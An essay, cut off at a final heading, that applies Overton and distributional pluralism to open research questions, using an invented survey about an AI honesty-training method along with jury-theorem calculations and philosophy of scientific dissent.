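# Overton pluralism and distributional pluralism applied to open research questions

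## What do the two proposals ask an AI system to say?

Overton pluralism and distributional pluralism are proposals for how an AI system should answer a question on which people disagree. Under Overton pluralism, the response contains every reasonable answer. Under distributional pluralism, the system gives each answer as often as a chosen group of people would give it. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defined both as forms of pluralistic alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that serve people with differing values and perspectives. The usual training methods fit a model to average human preference and so treat differences between people as noise.

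The paper is mostly about values and opinions, but its definitions are general, and it mentions mathematical proof writing as one setting where a model might encourage several approaches. So it is fair to ask what the proposals would mean for research.

A research question is open if competent researchers disagree about it and the available evidence does not settle it. Whether human activity is warming the climate is not an open question, because the evidence settles it even though people still argue about it. Many other questions are unanswered only because nobody has studied them, and these aren't open either, since there is no disagreement to report.

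How an assistant answers an open question matters more when many researchers ask the same few assistants. An assistant that gives everyone the same opinion can have wider influence than a senior colleague with a strong opinion, because it can sway a whole field rather than one department. Researchers who would otherwise have argued with each other then start from the same opinion. Sorensen and colleagues cite earlier work on a related problem, "algorithmic monoculture", in which unfairness increases because many decision makers rely on one algorithm.

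An invented question from AI alignment makes the proposals easier to compare. Method M successfully trains today's language models to be honest. Will it still work on much more capable ones? Suppose 100 specialists answer as follows.

| Position | Prediction about method M | Specialists out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A | It will work as it stands | 55 |
| B | It will work only with changes | 30 |
| C | It will fail | 12 |
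| D | It will work better than it does now | 3 |

### The definitions

Sorensen and colleagues start from a question x and its possible answers y. They count an answer as correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. No answer about method M meets either condition yet, because the more capable models needed to verify one don't exist, and 55 specialists out of 100 are not an overwhelming majority.

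Everything else in the scheme depends on reasonable answers, which rank below correct ones. An answer is reasonable if there is "suggestive, but inconclusive, evidence" for it, or if it is one "with which significant swaths of the population would agree". On a research question, an answer can pass one of these tests and fail the other. The scheme also allows extra restrictions imposed from above, for example for safety.

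The window, W(x), is the set of all reasonable answers to x:

W(x) = { y : y is a reasonable answer to x }

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of policy ideas that the general public finds acceptable at a given time. The AI version is broader in one respect, because an answer supported by evidence can fall within the window even if the public has never heard of it.

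A response is Overton-pluralistic if it contains all the answers in the window, whether as a list or combined in one text. The condition for a model as a whole is stricter: its output must equal W(x), so it can neither omit answers in the window nor add others. If all four positions on method M are reasonable, the Overton-pluralistic response includes A, B, C and D, even though one is held by 3 specialists and another by 55. The definition does not specify how much space each position gets or the order in which they appear.

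Distributional pluralism needs a reference population, the people whose answers the model should match. A model is distributionally pluralistic if it is as likely to give any particular answer as that population is. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works on the subject and its neighbours, write the condition as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

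The left side is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and the right side is the share of humans in the reference population g who give it. (The subscript M stands for "model", not method M.) The formula uses an "approximately equal" sign partly because the human share is itself estimated from a sample. If the 100 specialists are the reference population, the model should answer A in 55% of conversations, B in 30%, C in 12% and D in 3%. Distributional pluralism doesn't favor variety for its own sake. If 97 of the specialists had chosen A, a model that nearly always answered A would satisfy it.

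The same paper defines steerable pluralism as the aim that a model answer faithfully from whatever perspective the user specifies. If a user asks for the view of a specialist who expects method M to fail, a steerable model argues for C and doesn't revert to A.

Sorensen and colleagues warn that a single model may not be able to satisfy every definition of pluralism, and that Overton pluralism may conflict with distributional pluralism. In the example, each specialist holds one position, so a model that matches the specialists gives one position per response. A model that lists all four positions every time gives an answer that none of the 100 specialists gave.

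### Limits that the authors name

The Overton window is the obvious weak point. Sorensen and colleagues note that the procedure may be hard to scale if expert annotators decide what is reasonable. On a narrow research topic, the experts may be few and busy, and someone has to consult them for every new question.

If the window is badly drawn, the result can be false balance, which means presenting a poorly supported position as if it stood level with a well supported one. The standard example is the broadcaster who pairs a climate scientist with a climate change denier and gives each the same airtime, when about 97% of climate scientists agree. Something similar can happen even with a well-drawn window. Suppose a response about method M gives A and D a paragraph each, in the same tone. A reader new to the field could easily come away thinking that specialists are evenly split, when the numbers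 are 55 and 3. (Head counts are only a rough guide to support. If the 3 specialists had the better evidence, equal paragraphs would be unfair to *them*.)

As a remedy, the paper suggests stating the support or certainty for each answer, but it adds that the language models of the time were poor at this. There is some evidence from journalism that the remedy helps. Northwestern University (2022) described a study by Megan Imundo and David Rapp of news that presents "both sides" of climate change. When the researchers emphasized the broad expert consensus, participants gave less weight to the deniers. But Imundo and Rapp could cite a consensus, which an open research question lacks by definition. For method M, an honest answer would report a split of 55 to 30 to 12 to 3, and readers may not use a split as readily as they use a consensus.

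Overton pluralism does not suit yes-or-no replies, because an Overton-pluralistic response has to be long enough to include several answers.

Distributional pluralism also has problems. A model that gives answers in proportion to how common they are will often give a common opinion even if it is harmful. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the output could first be filtered through a window of reasonable answers. Random variation is also unwelcome wherever someone needs tight control over what a model does. Another problem is choosing the population. Sorensen and colleagues note that for general assistants such as ChatGPT, it is not clear whose distribution should be the target. The choice is no clearer for method M. The population could be everyone who publishes on machine learning, the few dozen people who have worked on honesty training, or the team that invented M, and their answers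 could differ a lot. Sorensen and colleagues also point out that even once a population is chosen, there may be no data on how often its members give each answer. This must be the normal case in research, since people rarely poll a field on its open questions.

### Scoring a response

For Overton pluralism, Wu and Bodhwani use two fractions. Let S be the set of positions that a response contains. In the notation of the window, their formulas are

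coverage = |S ∩ W(x)| / |W(x)|

validity = |S ∩ W(x)| / |S|

where the bars count the members of a set and S ∩ W(x) is the set of positions in both. Coverage is the share of the window that the response includes. Validity is the share of the response that belongs in the window.

Suppose a model answers the question about method M with positions A, B and E, where E is the claim that models above a certain size cannot lie, so the method won't matter. No specialist holds E and no evidence supports it. The response includes two of the four positions in the window, so its coverage is 2/4. Two of its three positions are in the window, so its validity is 2/3.

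Coverage alone is easy to game. A response that lists twenty positions, including A to D, has perfect coverage, but its validity is only 4/20. Wu and Bodhwani add that the scorer has to remove duplicates, since otherwise a model could restate one position in different words and get credit for each version.

Plain coverage also counts every position equally, however few people hold it. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) regard this as faithful to the original idea but impractical when there are many rare views, so they add a version that weights each view by the share of people who hold it. In one of their examples, about gun control, a response that reflected two of six viewpoints would score 0.33 without weights and about 0.66 with them, because roughly two thirds of participants held one of those two. For method M, weighting likewise raises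 the coverage of the response that names A, B and E from 0.50 to 0.55 + 0.30 = 0.85.

For research I think the lower number is often the more informative one.

C, the prediction that the method will fail, makes up most of what the response leaves out, and it is the prediction that a team about to rely on M most needs to hear. Weighting by prevalence makes the penalty for this omission only 0.12.

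These scores depend on what counts as including a position and on where the window ends. Poole-Dayan and colleagues count a view as covered only if the people who hold it feel that the response represents them, which is much stricter than requiring the response to name it. A passing remark that "some researchers are sceptical" might not satisfy the 12 who chose C. To set the limits of the window, Sorensen and colleagues suggest that one could poll for reasonableness and require a minimum level of support. With a minimum of 5%, D drops out of the window, and the coverage of the same response rises from 2/4 to 2/3.

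For distributional pluralism the score is a distance between two sets of percentages. A common choice, which Wu and Bodhwani give among others, is total variation distance:

TV = ½ × Σ |P_M(y) − P_H(y)|

The sum runs over all the answers. The result is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the two sides have no answer in common. Take a model that answers A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. Its distance from the specialists is

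½ × (|0.90 − 0.55| + |0.10 − 0.30| + |0 − 0.12| + |0 − 0.03|) = ½ × 0.70 = 0.35

35 of every 100 answers would have to change for the model to match the specialists. The table compares this lopsided model with two others.

| | Specialists | Lopsided model | Even model | Near match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 90% | 25% | 58% |
| B | 30% | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| C | 12% | 0% | 25% | 12% |
| D | 3% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
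| Distance from specialists | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.03 |

The lopsided model never gives failure as an answer. The even model predicts failure about twice as often as the specialists do, but its distance is the same as the lopsided model's. The near match has an excellent score but never gives D. Wu and Bodhwani make this last point with their own example, and recommend reporting both the overall distance and the answers a model has dropped.

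### Sampling an answer and reporting the shares

A model can convey a 55/30/12/3 percent split among specialists in two ways. It can sample, giving one position each time someone asks, so that the positions appear in those proportions over many conversations. Or it can report the shares, telling every user that 55% of specialists expect the method to work as it stands, 30% expect it to work only with changes, and so on.

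Only sampling fits the definition of distributional pluralism as written, since the definition concerns how likely the model is to give each answer. But a researcher who asks once has a 3% chance of getting D and a 55% chance of getting A, and can't tell from the answer alone that it was sampled. The spread appears only across the field's many users, so no single user sees it. A report of the shares shows each user the whole spread. It also covers every answer, so it comes close to Overton pluralism, and it counters false balance by showing how much support each answer has.

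A claim that a model "matches" a population means little unless one knows how the model expressed its answer, because the measured match varies with the method. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) tested how well models could express the opinions of groups such as Democrats or Republicans. When GPT-4 stated the percentages outright, its average total variation distance from the human answers was 0.229. The distance was 0.278 when it wrote out a sequence of 30 sample answers, and 0.550 when the researchers used the probabilities it assigned to each option. An even split across the options would have scored 0.363.

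Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a starker gap between describing a distribution and sampling from it. They instructed GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, giving one answer per call. It answered A in all 200 calls. When asked for the distribution in a single call, it correctly gave 70 and 30. They also tested 100 questions from American opinion surveys, where the model had to supply the percentages itself. Its single description was 0.22 away from the real respondents' answers, compared with 0.46 for the pooled answers of 100 simulated respondents.

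GPT-4o is an old model, and these numbers may not hold for current ones, but the direction of the result seems more likely to. Jang and colleagues saw the same heavy concentration on certain values when they asked five other model families for random numbers. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests built on behavioural science data, likewise found that most general-purpose models were more accurate when they stated a population's distribution than when researchers sampled from them. Models specialized for predicting human behaviour tended to show the opposite pattern.

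Part of the cause seems to be post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions. In all three model families where Jang and colleagues could compare a model before and after this stage, it sampled worse afterwards. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, interpret the loss of variety more favorably. They argue that post-training mostly removes irrelevant material and combines into one longer response what would previously have been spread across several, which amounts to a shift from distributional towards Overton pluralism.

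If that pattern holds for research questions, 100 researchers who each ask for a one-line verdict on method M will nearly all get the same one, probably A, and very few will hear the view of the 12 specialists who expect failure. A researcher who asks for the split of opinion should get a better answer, but the percentages can only be as accurate as the model's information about what specialists think, and there may be no survey on a question like this one for the model to have learned from.

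## What changes when the question has a true answer that nobody knows yet?

Either method M will keep more capable models honest or it won't. Nobody can check yet, but the answer doesn't depend on how many specialists expect it to work. Most work on pluralism starts from a different kind of question. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes pluralistic alignment as departing from machine learning's usual assumption that a task has a ground truth, meaning one right answer to train towards. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), the several reasonable responses to a question come from different groups of people, particularly when someone wants advice.

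Sorensen and colleagues allow that pluralism may be less necessary where there is a single correct objective. Their examples are the efficiency of a system and performance in a two-player game, where anyone can measure the result. An open research question also has one right answer, but no measurement can reveal it yet, so the reason to give several answers is that nobody knows which one is right.

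### Evidence or support

Since the 2024 definition of a reasonable answer accepts either suggestive evidence *or* wide support, there are four combinations to consider.

| | Example | In a window built on evidence alone? | In a window built on support alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence and support | P ≠ NP: some problems are quick to check but not quick to solve | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence, little support | Continental drift in the 1920s | Yes | No |
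| Support, little evidence | There is intelligent life elsewhere in our galaxy | No | Yes |
| Neither | Position E: models above a certain size cannot lie | No | No |

Decades of searching have turned up no fast way to solve the hardest problems of the kind that P ≠ NP concerns, and most theorists expect that none exists. Alfred Wegener could point to matching fossils and rocks on both sides of the Atlantic, but most geologists rejected his theory of drifting continents, partly because he had no convincing mechanism. Many people believe in intelligent aliens, though no observation yet points to any. (The huge number of planets shows how many chances there were, but not how likely each one was to succeed.)

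The definition as written includes every position except E. A window based only on support would have excluded Wegener's theory of continental drift in 1925, though its main claim turned out to be right. Using only evidence avoids that mistake, but someone has to judge what counts as suggestive evidence, which is harder than running a poll. Distinguishing a scientist like Wegener from a crank is a separate problem, for which philosophers have proposed several criteria.

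In practice, the evidence half of the definition could easily have no effect. Sorensen and colleagues suggest building the window by surveying a population, grouping the responses and then filtering out unreasonable ones. An answer that nobody in the survey gives never reaches the filter, however good the evidence for it.

Their definition of a *correct* answer has a similar "or", which causes more serious problems because it lets an answer qualify by overwhelming agreement without verification. For most of history, nearly everyone would have agreed that a heavy stone falls faster than a light one, even without air resistance. The agreement criterion was presumably meant for questions such as whether cruelty is wrong, but only verification should count on a matter of fact.

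### What agreement is worth

No experiment can determine how much risk of a dishonest model is acceptable in a hospital, and the patients who would bear the risk have some claim to a say. If a third of them hold a view, a response that leaves it out ignores people with a stake in the matter. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) makes a similar distinction, arguing that checking a model's claims while it runs might help with conflicts that come from factual errors or deception, but that many of the deepest dilemmas come from unresolved questions in ethics.

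The line isn't perfectly sharp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that it is controversial whether moral judgments can be correct. Someone who thinks they can be might treat support for a moral view as evidence that it is correct. But the patients' claim to a say doesn't depend on that dispute, and nobody has a similar claim on a factual question such as the mass of the electron.

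On a matter of fact, support counts only as a sign of something else. A million believers in aliens are no evidence of aliens if they would have believed in them anyway. A standard way to put this is the likelihood ratio:

P(people agree with A | A is true) / P(people agree with A | A is false)

If the ratio is 1, their agreement is no evidence for A.

For specialists the ratio is usually above 1, because experiments let the facts influence their opinions. Expert agreement is therefore often the best evidence an outsider has. A hospital manager can't rerun the experiments on method M, and might need a year to read the papers that the specialists already know. Disagreement can also be useful. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* that it is valuable for many complex tasks with objective answers, as well as for subjective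 or political questions. One benefit they list is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how far to trust one's own reading of the evidence. A specialist who is certain of A should probably be less certain after learning that 45 of 100 colleagues chose something else.

That is a good reason to tell users what specialists think. But if 55% of specialists choose A, it doesn't follow that A is 55% likely.

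### Why the share of experts is not the probability of truth

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and not-A. All 100 specialists have read the same experiment, which makes A 80% likely, and they have no other information. If each has to name one answer, they all name A, so the share of specialists who answer A is 100% even though the probability that A is true is 80%. Asking another thousand people who have read the same experiment changes neither number.

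Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove a general version of this. Each juror in their model sees the same evidence and is more likely than not to interpret it as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches, but can't exceed, the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. In their example, the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, and adding jurors doesn't help because they are all looking at the same hair. Dietrich and List think many expert panels are in this position.

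The share of specialists who favor A can also be lower than the probability of A. Suppose each specialist has a 30% chance of misreading the experiment, so that they split 70 to 30 for A. A split that wide leaves almost no doubt about which answer the experiment supports, so the probability of A is still about 80%.

Now suppose that the 100 people judge independently, each from a separate experiment. Each is right 60% of the time, and they split 60 to 40 for A. Before anyone counts the votes, A and not-A are equally likely. A person is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely to choose A if it is true as if it is false. So each vote for A multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each vote against divides them by 1.5. The 40 votes against cancel 40 of the votes for, which leaves 20:

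odds for A = 1.5^20 ≈ 3,300 to 1

The share is 60% and the probability is about 99.97%.

This reasoning goes back to Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, adds the prior probability that Condorcet's formula left out. In terms of odds, the result is

odds after the vote = odds before × (p / (1 − p))^(h − k)

where p is each person's chance of being right, h is the number of votes for A and k is the number against. The margin h − k matters, but the proportion does not. List compares a 12–0 vote with a 507–493 vote. If p is 60% and the prior odds are even, the unanimous dozen give odds of about 130 to 1, and the almost evenly divided thousand give about 290 to 1, because their margin is 14 rather than 12. The starting point matters as well. If A had been a 1,000-to-1 long shot, a 60–40 vote would only have brought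 it to about 3.3 to 1 in favor.

These calculations make strong assumptions: everyone has the same known chance p of being right, p is above one half and is the same whether A is true or false, and people's errors are independent given the truth. The results also depend heavily on setting p at 60%. If p were 51%, the 60–40 split would give odds of only 2.2 to 1 for A, and if p were 45%, the same split would be strong evidence *against* A.

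Nobody knows p for a real field. In *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, Romeijn and Atkinson start by treating every possible competence as equally likely, then update that estimate using the vote. The size of the group then matters along with the margin, which seems sensible, since a 507–493 vote suggests that the voters are barely more accurate than chance. If every competence between 50% and 100% is equally likely at the start, the odds that the majority is right are about 8,000 to 1 for the 12–0 vote, 2 to 1 for the 507–493 vote, and 42 to 1 for the 60–40 vote.

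The independence assumption also fails in real fields. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who never influence one another can still make the same errors, because they share evidence, concepts and methods. Separate experiments don't fully solve this. For example, a liquid's acidity can spoil a chemical test for every chemist who tries it. Similarly, 100 teams could test method M separately and all be wrong about more capable models, because they had only today's models to test.

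Suppose instead that the 100 people work in ten labs of ten, each lab runs one experiment, and everyone adopts their own lab's result. If six labs get results that favor A and four get results against it, the split is still 60 to 40, but the margin is now only two experiments, so the odds are 1.5² = 2.25 to 1.

| What the specialists have to go on | Share choosing A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
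| One experiment that all have read | 100% | 80% |
| One experiment that all have read and 30% have misread | 70% | 80% |
| 100 separate experiments | 60% | 99.97% |
| Ten experiments, one per lab | 60% | 69% |

In most research fields, specialists share some of their evidence but not all of it. They read the same important papers and learn the same techniques, but some also run their own experiments or know things that others don't. Discussion makes their opinions more alike, though it usually makes each of them a better judge too. An assistant that knows only that specialists split 55/30/12/3 on method M can't turn those numbers into the probability that M will work. It would also need to know how much separate evidence the specialists in the largest group have.

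The exponential time hypothesis in theoretical computer science provided an example of this in 2026. It says that finding out whether any assignment of values makes a logical formula true takes, in the worst case, time that grows exponentially with the number of variables (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). Many researchers assumed the hypothesis and built other results on it. They believed it for much the same reason, that nobody had found an algorithm fast enough to contradict it. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both posted proofs that it is false, and a simpler refutation followed within about a month (Cook, 2026, *An elementary refutation of ETH*). Counting believers in September would have provided little evidence about whether a faster algorithm existed.

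A vote also doesn't show how sure each voter is. The theorist Ryan Williams estimated a 20% chance that P = NP. On the blog Computational Complexity (2018), Lance Fortnow called that estimate nearly 20 percentage points too high. Both would presumably choose P ≠ NP in a poll, and the result would not show that Williams had serious doubts.

### Which proposal suits which disagreement

Some claims that appear to conflict are compatible. *Why do experts disagree?* (Deroover, Knight and colleagues, 2022) classifies the causes of expert disagreement, with examples mainly from health and nutrition. One source says coffee is bad for the heart and another says it prevents type 2 diabetes. Both could be right, but a reader deciding whether to drink coffee still feels caught between them. An assistant that presented these as rival positions would make the confusion worse.

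Research disagreements can involve a mix of facts, methods, definitions, values, and views on which approach deserves effort. The mix matters because popular support can make an answer reasonable mainly where values are at issue. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) studied this mix in arguments about AI risk. They used several language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast and find the premises optimists and pessimists differ on. They called a difference a root if it would remain after the two sides had resolved the others.

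On existential risk, 40.1% of the roots were about causes, 25.7% about forecasts and 19.0% about current facts, which together make up about 85%. Another 11.1% were about values. For instance, Yann LeCun, an optimist about AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. Values played a larger part in the debate about AI companionship, although that sample was small. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of researchers. Speakers also often leave their values unstated, and the models that filled in unstated premises may have missed some. Still, if technical work on AI safety has a similar mix, popular support does not make an answer reasonable for most of its open questions.

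For questions of fact, including forecasts and causes, Overton pluralism fits best, provided that positions are included because of evidence. Koçak and colleagues expect new evidence to update forecasts, and research and critical tests to narrow disputes about causes. A response that gives the evidence for each position, separately from how many specialists hold it, helps the reader know what to watch for. Sampling fits badly because a model that matches the specialists on method M gives a wrong answer in 45% of conversations if A is true, and in 88% if C is true. Reporting what share of specialists holds each position is still useful, as long as nobody mistakes the shares for probabilities.

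Disagreements about method concern what counts as good evidence. Two specialists might agree on every result from today's models but disagree about whether those results are evidence about more capable ones. Overton pluralism also suits these disagreements, but the response has to connect each conclusion to the method behind it. Otherwise the reader can't tell that A and C depend on the same choice of method. The distribution of opinion is less helpful here, since it may partly reflect which methods people learned. Deroover and colleagues also list competence, financial interests and worldview among the causes of expert disagreement, and any of these can change the distribution without a change in the evidence.

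When specialists disagree about a definition, the assistant should first separate the meanings and then answer under each one, rather than start with either proposal. This is close to steerable pluralism, with the user choosing the definition. For example, one specialist may call a model honest if it never states what it believes is false, while another also requires that it never leave the user with a false impression. They might choose A and C while expecting the same behavior from future models. Listing A and C as rivals would present a difference in definitions as a factual dispute, and reporting the percentage who chose each would measure how popular each definition is.

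The two proposals were mainly meant for questions about values, and both work more or less as intended there. If someone asks what failure rate would be acceptable before deploying a model trained with M, an Overton-pluralistic response can include any view that many people hold. Distributional pluralism is useful to someone who wants to know what people think. The reference population should probably include the people who would bear the risk, since specialists in honesty training have no special authority over how much risk others should accept.

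Which approach deserves effort depends on facts, on values, and on what everyone else is doing. A researcher who thinks that M will probably work can still want a few teams to prepare for its failure. If every researcher gets the same recommendation, too many may end up on one approach, even if the advice is good for each of them individually. Sampling is attractive here because it sends different people in different directions. But the spread of opinion is not necessarily a good division of research effort. If 3% of specialists favor an approach that would take little effort to test and would be very valuable if it worked, it may deserve far more than 3% of the field's time.

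## By what test is a dissenting research position reasonable?

A good Overton window would have included Wegener's theory of continental drift in 1925, but it would not include every refutation of Einstein that physicists receive in the mail. Philosophers and sociologists of science have proposed several tests for distinguishing reasonable dissent from unreasonable dissent. Most of them were writing about questions on which there is a consensus, and by dissent they mean disagreement with a widely accepted claim. Position C is a minority view, held by 12 of the 100 specialists on method M, but their field has no consensus, so not every test applies to it.

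### Disagreement between reasonable people

The usual starting point is the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked in *Political Liberalism* (1993) why intelligent and fair-minded people go on disagreeing. He answered that disagreement needn't be a sign of stupidity or selfishness, because some of its causes affect everyone who reasons carefully. He called these causes the burdens of judgment. Evidence can be complex and conflicting. People who agree about which considerations matter can still weigh them differently. Concepts are vague in borderline cases, and a person's life experience affects how they assess evidence. The other two burdens concern values. There can be strong moral considerations on both sides of a question, and no society has room for every value.

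Rawls was writing about religion, morality and politics, but he noted that the burdens of judgment concerning evidence, weight, concepts and experience apply mainly to theoretical reasoning. They fit method M well because specialists have results only from today's models, weigh those results differently, and don't all mean the same thing by "honest".

Rawls's burdens of judgment explain how a disagreement can be reasonable without showing that a particular one is. Someone who thinks tobacco is harmless can also point to complicated evidence and unusual life experience. For Rawls, "reasonable" applies primarily to people rather than beliefs, and a fair-minded person can believe something that the evidence has refuted. He also didn't treat all of science as open to reasonable disagreement. He thought citizens may rely on uncontroversial scientific conclusions when they justify basic laws to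 one another, but someone still has to decide which conclusions are controversial.

### Norms for a critical community

The philosopher Helen Longino looks at the community instead of the person. On her account, which Nash (2019), in *On the Political Costs of Scientific Dissent*, explains in detail, scientific knowledge comes from criticism between people with different points of view, because they notice assumptions that a single person or group would miss. She gives four norms that a community has to meet for criticism to work:

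1. Public venues: there are recognized places, such as journals and conferences, where people can criticize research.
2. Uptake of criticism: members of the community respond to critics and are willing to change their minds.
3. Shared standards: critics appeal to publicly recognized standards, which are themselves open to criticism.
4. Tempered equality of intellectual authority: anyone with the skills to observe, analyse and criticize gets a serious hearing, including outsiders. The equality is "tempered" because people still differ in how much they know about the subject.

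Philosophers have turned these norms into a test of dissent by asking whether dissenters follow them too, above all whether they respond to criticism and share some standards with everyone else. Wegener does well on this test because he published four editions of his book, partly to answer critics, and argued from the same fossils and rocks that geologists used.

Kristen Intemann and Inmaculada de Melo-Martín argued in 2014 that neither uptake nor shared standards can separate good dissent from bad. Uptake is hard to apply because someone has to judge whether dissenters are ignoring their critics or have listened and remain unconvinced. Miller (2021), in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, agrees that this is a serious problem, especially when a company is manufacturing doubt. A tobacco firm can always answer its critics with one more study, and the norm sets no point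 at which everyone else may stop replying. Replying also takes time. Nash describes an astrophysicist who strictly is the one violating the norm, because he leaves most emails about supposed errors in Einstein's equations unread so that answering them doesn't crowd out his other duties.

The two sides often share a standard but disagree about whether anyone has broken it, as when one group sees a signal in the data and another sees noise. A standard as broad as "fit the evidence" excludes almost nobody, since nearly every dissenter claims to meet it. A narrower standard may exclude people who dispute the standard itself. For example, a specialist who doesn't accept tests on today's models as evidence about much stronger ones is rejecting the way most colleagues work, and may be right to do so.

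Defenders of Longino's account have tried to repair it. Kirstin Borgerson suggests separating the certainty needed for action from the certainty needed for knowledge. If governments acted on good but incomplete evidence, companies would gain less by prolonging a controversy. Miller replies that a community still needs to know when it may close a question. Another proposal is to fairly divide the work of answering dissent, so that dissenters can't keep demanding replies they have already had. That seems sensible, but someone must still judge whether the earlier replies were adequate.

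Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, looks at motives instead, and considers dissent suspect if the dissenters act in bad faith and stand to lose money if the consensus prevails. But bad faith is hard for outsiders to detect, and Oreskes accepts that industry-funded research can be valuable if scientists disclose the funding and criticism remains effective. Miller points out that this leads back to Longino's norms. If the three specialists who hold position D all worked for the company that sells method M, readers should be told, but D could still be true.

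### Who pays for a mistake

In 2015, Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed a test based on inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. They regard dissent from a hypothesis as harmful to knowledge if four conditions all hold: wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would have severe consequences, the dissenting research violates conventional standards, it protects producers from risk at the public's expense, and the producers and the public are mostly different people. The tobacco industry's campaign meets all four conditions. The denial that HIV causes AIDS does not, because it went against the interests of the companies that sell AIDS drugs. In *On epistemically detrimental dissent* (2017), Le Bihan and Amadi object more generally that severe consequences and outside agendas are neither necessary nor sufficient for dissent to be harmful. In their view,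 the harm comes from skewed science that reaches the public effectively.

Miller keeps the concern with risk but replaces the four conditions with three. Dissent is inappropriate if it fails any one of them:

1. Political legitimacy: a politically legitimate process produced the dissenting view and, if anyone has made it a basis for public action, led to that decision. Massive lobbying would violate this condition.
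2. Fairness: the risks that come from accepting the dissent, with their harms and benefits, fall justly on the different members and groups of society.
3. Workable evidential thresholds: the dissenters' standards of evidence allow meaningful claims, and the dissenters haven't knowingly made some results very unlikely from the start.

Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. Miller thinks a limit of 4.6% or 6% would work just as well, but not one of 45%. With that limit, nearly half of all tests for effects that don't exist would count as significant. He also describes an industry researcher who fed ladybugs genetically modified corn. After eight days, almost all had died. In the next experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and concluded that the corn was safe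 for ladybugs. A team that tested method M only in conversations too short for models to start lying would be doing much the same.

Legitimacy and fairness are more questionable as tests of a position, because a view can serve an unjust interest and still be true. Miller replies that values enter into research itself, for instance when scientists decide how much evidence is enough, so bad value judgments make for bad claims. This is a decent reply for Miller's purpose, which is to help policy makers decide which scientists to rely on, but it works less well for deciding which answers belong in a window of reasonable ones. An honest laboratory and a lobbyist can give the same answer, and if the laboratory has good evidence for it, the lobbyist's conduct is no reason to leave it out.

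The two sides may disagree about the risks themselves. People who denied that HIV causes AIDS, for example, said that the drugs were causing the symptoms, so each side accused the other of endangering patients. Miller proposes applying the fairness condition using whichever view is more likely to rest on knowledge. A consensus probably rests on knowledge if researchers mean the same things by their terms, several kinds of evidence seem to support it, and people from varied backgrounds share it. This settles the AIDS case, but there is no consensus on method M to examine in this way, so Miller's proposal doesn't help if the 55 and the 12 disagree about the dangers of relying on the method.

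### Acting without a perfect test

De Melo-Martín and Intemann conclude from the failure of the tests that trying to discourage bad dissent, which they call "targeting" it, is misguided and dangerous. They think the real problem is that people wrongly believe a good policy requires a scientific consensus, or that a consensus is enough to justify a policy. Their remedy is to teach people otherwise.

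Nash (2018), in *In defense of “targeting” some dissent about science*, answers with what Nash calls the Probability Argument. It has four premises:

1. When a hypothesis bears on a policy, people's support for the policy can depend on how probable they think the hypothesis is.
2. Non-experts estimate that probability from what experts tell them and from higher-order evidence, such as how far the experts agree.
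3. Some dissent gives them a false picture of both.
4. Limiting such dissent can help some of them to make better estimates.

So limiting dissent is sometimes a sound way to reduce its effect on policy. Nash gives the example of León, who dislikes government interference. News reports have persuaded him that scientists are deeply divided, so he thinks there is at most a one-in-three chance that second-hand smoke at work raises a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by 15 to 20%. He strongly opposes a workplace smoking ban. When he learns that the probability is at least 95%, he weakly supports the ban. León's mistake was about the probability. He never believed that policy requires a consensus, so teaching him that it doesn't would not have changed his view.

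The main objection to limiting dissent is that it will sometimes suppress a scientist who is right, as Wegener was about continental drift, and may lead other scientists to censor themselves. Nash replies that leaving dissent alone can silence people too. When Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, questioned the cause of AIDS, he stifled disagreement about policy within his own party. Editors and teachers also have to choose what to give space to, whether or not philosophers give them a test. Nash suggests they ask whether a view has already had a fair hearing and an adequate answer, and how airing it in that forum would affect the audience. Aird (2025), in *On the Perils of Engaging*, focuses on people who only watch an exchange with a dissenter, and argues that philosophers have neglected the risks to them.

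The Probability Argument gives less reason to omit a position from an AI system's answer than it might seem. A false impression of how scientists were divided misled León. An answer that mentioned the dissenters and how few they were would have corrected it, perhaps better than one that left them out, since he had already heard of them. On an open question, accuracy can require including more dissent, because a reader who never hears of position C will be too confident in method M.

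### What insiders ignore

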